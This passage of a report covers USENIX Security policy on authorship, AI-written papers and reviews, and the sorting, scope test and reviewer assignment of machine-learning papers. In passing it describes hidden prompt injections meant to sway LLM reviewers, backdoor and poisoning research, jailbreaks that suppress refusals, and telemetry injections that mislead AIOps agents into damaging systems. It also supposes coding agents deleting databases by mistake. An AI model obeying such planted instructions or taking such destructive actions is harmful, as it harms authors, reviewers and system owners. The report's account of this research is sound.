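- They made a substantial intellectual contribution to the idea, design or implementation.
- They helped write the paper, or critically reviewed or revised it.
- They approved the final text and accept responsibility for the whole work.

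Obtaining the funding or running the research group is not enough to qualify someone as an author. The policy forbids gift authorship, which is listing someone who did not earn credit, and ghost authorship, which is omitting a person who earned it. USENIX can reject or retract a paper for violations, and it corrects lesser ones with an erratum.

The policy addresses the chairs' worry more directly than the cap does. Someone who contributed to 39 papers is a legitimate author of all of them, but someone who only supervised the group should not be listed on any. The policy also forbids removing contributors' names, which Doupé feared would happen, so an author with eight finished papers must hold one back or send it to another conference. But USENIX did not adopt contribution statements, so the chairs see only a list of names and a set of confirmations. They are unlikely to spot gift or ghost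 authors unless a co-author complains. The policy also allows pseudonyms, and because the organisers never learn who a pseudonymous author is, they cannot count that person's other papers towards the cap. USENIX expects such cases to be rare.

### Papers and reviews written with AI

AI tools let authors produce papers faster, but each paper still needs several human readers. For the 2026 edition, USENIX asked for "self-respecting work" that respects reviewers' time and warned that the chairs might desk-reject papers that fell short. It did not list permitted or forbidden uses of AI, so authors could hardly tell whether they could have a model draft their introduction.

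The 2027 policy allows AI tools, but USENIX treats anything they fabricate as academic misconduct by the authors. This includes invented claims or references, falsified results and wrong author names in references. The chairs may desk-reject the paper or impose another sanction at their discretion. They will need that discretion because a wrong name can also result from copying a database entry carelessly. The new authorship policy adds only that an AI cannot be an author, and leaves other rules on AI to each conference.

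Gianluca Stringhini of Boston University develops Hallucinator, the chairs' program for checking references. According to Boston University, it supports 13 sources of reference data, including databases of computer science literature, medical literature and US legislation. Automatic checks take none of the reviewers' time, and an invented reference is good evidence that nobody read the text carefully. But a genuine source may be missing from all 13, so a person has to look at the results. Stringhini calls fabricated citations "just a symptom we can measure", and a paper with perfect references can still contain made-up experiments.

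Neither the 2026 nor the 2027 call for papers has a rule on reviewers' use of AI, but both require reviewers to keep submissions confidential and to read them only to evaluate them. The 2026 call allowed the chairs to desk-reject papers containing prompt injections, here meaning hidden instructions intended to make a language model judge the paper favourably. These instructions work only if a reviewer gives the paper to a model.

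Pöpper argues in her post for NDSS that a reviewer who has AI summarise a paper or draft a review breaks confidentiality, because unpublished work reaches a third party's model. On that reading, USENIX's existing rule already forbids pasting a submission into a commercial chatbot. The rule would not obviously forbid using a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer, because that shares the paper with nobody. Her other objection, that AI encourages superficial checklist reviews that miss deep flaws in method or new insights, would still apply. At NDSS, reviewers and authors accused each other of using AI, and the chairs had to examine the accusations one by one.

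## How machine-learning papers are sorted, screened and assigned to reviewers

### How many papers concern machine learning

In their opening remarks for 2024, Balzarotti and Xu reported that machine-learning security was the most common topic among rejected papers, with 975. Security analysis was the most common topic among accepted papers, with 243.

The figure of 975 equals more than half of the roughly 1,760 papers that reviewers rejected that year. However, authors can give a paper several topics, so the counts for all topics can add up to more than the number of papers. For example, a paper on detecting malware with a neural network might count under both machine learning and malware. The acceptance rate for machine-learning papers cannot be calculated from 975 alone, because it also depends on how many were accepted.

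The two rankings show that machine-learning security had more rejections and fewer acceptances than security analysis, so its acceptance rate must have been lower. It had 975 rejections and at most 242 acceptances, which puts the rate below 20%. Usable security (26.7%) and hardware security (23.2%) had higher rates. But the whole conference accepted 17.6% to 19.1% of submissions, so machine-learning papers may have done about as well as the average. If each paper counts only once under the topic, around half of the year's submissions were listed under it.

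The pattern was similar at NDSS 2025, which had an overall acceptance rate of 16.1%. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) ranks "ML/AI/LLM Security" (LLM stands for large language model) first among both rejected and accepted papers. In her post for NDSS, Pöpper called it the dominant submission topic. She noted that its acceptance rate was not the highest, and suggested that the area was competitive and perhaps noisy, with papers of mixed quality. That may be right, but a topic this large would rarely have the highest rate anyway. It makes up so much of the total that its rate stays close to the average, while a few accepted papers can give a small topic the highest rate.

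The 2025 and 2026 programs list only accepted papers, so they can't show how machine-learning submissions fared, but they do show that the organisers changed how they group the work. The 2025 program had a session called "LLM Security and Attacks" (USENIX, 2025). For 2026, USENIX named sessions after its new topic areas, and "Security of ML 1" ran in the first slot of the opening day. Six of its eight papers concern backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later triggers. The other two concern the poisoning of model files and of systems that look up documents for a language model.

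### From one topic area to two

In its 2025 call, USENIX put two quite different kinds of research in a single area called "ML and AI security and privacy". One applies machine learning to security problems, for example by training a model to spot phishing sites. The other studies the security and privacy of machine learning itself, for example by tricking a chatbot into leaking its owner's emails. An expert on one may know little about the other.

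For 2026, USENIX replaced this area with two, Security of ML and Privacy of ML. It told authors who used ML for security to choose the topic closest to the problem they were solving. USENIX keeps this division in its 2027 call. Counts of Security of ML papers from 2026 onwards will therefore not be comparable with the 975 from 2024, which probably included many papers that used ML for security.

USENIX illustrates the rule with four papers from earlier editions, and its USENIX guidance for 2027 uses the same ones:

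| Paper | Use of machine learning | Primary topic |
|---|---|---|
| *KnowPhish* | Language models detect phishing websites | Web security |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* | Researchers evaluate models that look for flaws in software | Software security |
| *PentestGPT* | Language models help with penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses | System security |
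| *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* | Attackers target the language model itself | Security of ML |

*PentestGPT* uses a language model to help carry out attacks, but the target is an ordinary computer system, so the paper belongs with system security. Prompt injection is different because its hidden instructions work only on language models.

In another of USENIX's examples, a new attack on a machine-learning pipeline for detecting phishing websites goes under web security. USENIX apparently chooses the topic by what the attacked system is for, so authors who went only by the name "Security of ML" would probably choose the wrong topic.

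The examples also leave out papers in which criminals use the model. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, accepted in Cycle 1 of 2026, describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. Emails that a language model tailored to each recipient got almost three times the click rate of generic phishing emails, at about $0.03 per email. By the logic of the other examples, the problem is phishing, so the paper belongs with web security or human aspects.

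### How the topic affects who reviews a paper

According to Doupé, reviewers at a typical leading security conference bid for papers, and the chairs then assign them. USENIX doesn't explain how much weight its chairs give to topics. But reviewers can use topics to find papers they might want to bid for, and a paper's topic is one of the few things the chairs know about it in the week between registration and submission.

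If *KnowPhish* had been submitted under Security of ML, it might have gone to experts on attacking models, who could judge how the system was trained but might not know how phishers disguise their sites. Under web security, it is more likely to reach people who study phishing. They can tell whether the detector would be useful but might miss a technical mistake, such as testing the model on sites that also appear in its training data.

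Ideally, each paper would have one reviewer of each kind. The chairs make the final assignment, so they can arrange this if they notice that a paper needs it. A poor match does the most damage in the first round, when authors cannot yet reply to their reviews and can no longer change the paper's topics.

### The scope test

Papers on the security or privacy of machine learning must also pass a scope test. In the 2025 call, USENIX already warned that it might reject any paper without a clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems. Since 2026, it has told machine-learning authors that it *will* desk-reject papers that are out of scope, and it has explained what it expects.

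A contribution must be relevant to "the broader systems security community". USENIX doesn't define this further, but it names attacks that qualify, including data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), model stealing, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Authors can study any stage from the selection of training data to deployment. They can also study defences, how much a defence reduces performance, or ways to investigate and recover from an attack.

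USENIX also asks every paper for a threat model, an account of the attack that the authors have in mind. It must have four parts, which USENIX names without defining. In ordinary use they mean:

- **Attacker:** who is attacking, and what they know and can do.
- **Threat surfaces:** the parts of the system that the attacker can reach, which may lie outside the learning algorithm.
- **Generality:** how widely the attack works, for example on models that the authors did not design it for.
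- **Practicality:** whether someone could carry out the attack under realistic conditions.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, another Cycle 1 paper from 2026, fits all four. It concerns companies that let language-model agents diagnose and repair their computer systems. The attacker is anyone who can send requests to such a system. Some requests cause errors that are recorded in the telemetry (the logs and measurements that the agents read). These records mislead the agents into taking actions that damage the system. The threat surface is the telemetry, and the attacker does not need direct access to the model. The attack needs no prior knowledge of the target, which supports its generality, and it is fully automated, which makes it more practical.

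Papers on robustness must also involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system's performance, either arbitrarily or in a targeted way. USENIX excludes work that mainly makes a model more accurate or efficient, and gives robustness to noisy data as an example.

In one invented example, researchers train a car's road-sign classifier to cope with rain, dirt and random camera noise, halving its error rate in bad weather. This could save lives, but the paper is out of scope because it involves no attacker trying to cause a crash.

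In the other paper, which is in scope, the researchers defend the same classifier against an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign to make the car read it as a speed limit sign. The attacker can reach the sign but not the car's software, and the threat surfaces are the camera and the classifier. The researchers show generality by testing several classifiers and kinds of sign, and practicality by driving past real signs in different light.

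The difference affects the science as well as the framing. Robustness to noise depends on how often the classifier fails on average. An attacker looks for the one pattern of stickers that makes it fail, however rarely that pattern would arise by chance, so a classifier can do very well in the first paper's tests and still be easy to attack. Adding a sentence about an attacker who makes the camera noisy therefore wouldn't bring the rain paper into scope. The paper would have to test the worst noise that such a person could produce.

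Many real papers are harder to place. Suppose the sticker researchers had only altered digital images and had assumed that the attacker had a complete copy of the model. Their paper would still involve a deliberate adversary, but it would make a weak case that the attack was practical. USENIX asks authors to state clearly how practical an attack is, but sets no minimum level of practicality. The chairs might let the reviewers judge whether the attack is practical enough, or decide that the paper belongs at a machine-learning conference.

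### Is the test a good idea?

USENIX justifies the test by saying that the symposium "remains a systems security venue". Another likely reason is to save reviewers' time, though the saving is probably modest. In 2024 every paper that followed the rules went to at least two reviewers, so the 975 rejected machine-learning papers took at least 1,950 reviews, or 29% of the year's total. If the chairs had desk-rejected a tenth of those papers as out of scope, they would have saved about 200 first-round reviews, or roughly half a review per committee member.

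The case for the threat model is better because a clear one gives reviewers something more definite to check than novelty. They can ask whether the attacker could really get the access that the authors assume, and whether the experiments match that attacker. In the interview study that Doupé presents, 19 of the 21 reviewers named novelty as a criterion for judging papers, while only nine named correctness. One former chair called novelty "definitely subjective" and said that security has no established metrics. Reviewers will still disagree about novelty even when the threat model is clear.

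The main drawback of the test is that security and machine-learning conferences may both reject useful work. For example, the people who secure company databases would want to read a study of coding agents that delete those databases by mistake, and the remedies, such as tighter permissions and isolated test environments, are the same ones they would use against an intruder. But there is no attacker, so the paper would have difficulty meeting the requirement for a threat model. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference might also reject it because it contains no new learning method.

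A strict reading of practicality could also exclude papers that warn of future attacks. Some attacks that are too expensive today may become cheap in a few years, and defenders would benefit from hearing about them beforehand. USENIX's wording leaves room for such papers if their authors are frank about the present limits.

The papers accepted in Cycle 1 of 2026 suggest that the chairs don't interpret "systems" narrowly. *JailbreakScope* studies what happens inside five language models under seven jailbreak strategies. Its authors found that jailbreaks strengthen the internal components that favour compliance and suppress those that produce refusals. The abstract presents a way to explain known attacks but no new attack or defence. The paper would fit easily at a machine-learning conference. However, a list of accepted papers can't show how many similar ones the chairs turned away.

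The requirement for a deliberate adversary is the easiest for authors to check before they submit. Relevance to the broader community is much harder to predict, and it is a questionable basis for desk rejection because authors would get no chance to argue for a borderline paper.

### Finding reviewers who know machine learning

Even with a strict scope test, the chairs would still have to assign hundreds of machine-learning papers. At the 2024 average of 18.8 reviews per person, two reviews of each of the 975 rejected papers would have taken up the full review load of 104 of the 356 committee members. This estimate excludes the accepted papers and any second-round reviews.

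The 2024 chairs come closest to describing how they dealt with this. In their USENIX message, they say they chose committee members with two aims, to get high-quality reviews and to match the committee's expertise to the submitted topics. They also recruited members between cycles, which helps with the match because chairs can see which topics were short of reviewers in the previous cycle. Given how common machine learning was, they very likely recruited people who work on it, but they don't say so. They mention machine learning only as one of the groups into which they divided candidates for paper awards.

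The chairs accepted nominations for the 2025 committee, including self-nominations, until 24 May 2024, according to the notice reproduced in MyHuiban's *Conference Information* (2024). The notice encourages nominations from under-represented groups but doesn't single out any research field.

The USENIX proceedings list the 2025 committee members only by name and affiliation, but many are known for research on attacking machine-learning models. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind had also served in 2024. Florian Tramèr, Neil Gong, Sahar Abdelnabi, Yang Zhang, Jinyuan Jia and Dario Pasquini were not on the 2024 list. Jia co-wrote a paper in the 2025 session on language models, and Pasquini was first author on the AIOps paper.

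These additions suggest that the committee gained expertise in machine learning, but they don't show that the chairs set out to recruit it or that specialists made up a larger share of the committee. The committee grew by more than 130 people between the two editions, so almost any field would have gained members. To measure the change, someone would have to classify all of the roughly 850 entries on the two lists by publication record, then check the confidential review records to see who read which papers.

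Olya Ohrimenko, one of the nine vice co-chairs for 2025, has published on privacy in machine learning, but USENIX doesn't assign any of the nine to a subject area. For 2027, USENIX lists an AI Integrity Chair among the organisers but doesn't describe the job on that page. The title suggests someone who deals with authors' use of AI, such as fabricated references, rather than finding reviewers for machine-learning papers. None of these calls, messages and committee lists documents a dedicated campaign to recruit machine-learning reviewers.

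ACM CCS has made the responsibility explicit. Its *Program Committee* page for 2026 lists a separate track for the security and privacy of machine learning, with its own chairs at UMass Amherst, CISPA and University College London. Track chairs who work in the field know who is qualified to review a paper, and are probably quicker to recognize an old attack. But a paper like *KnowPhish* has to go to either the web track or the machine-learning track. USENIX has a single committee, so its chairs can more easily assign such a paper one reviewer from each field, provided they have recruited enough of both.
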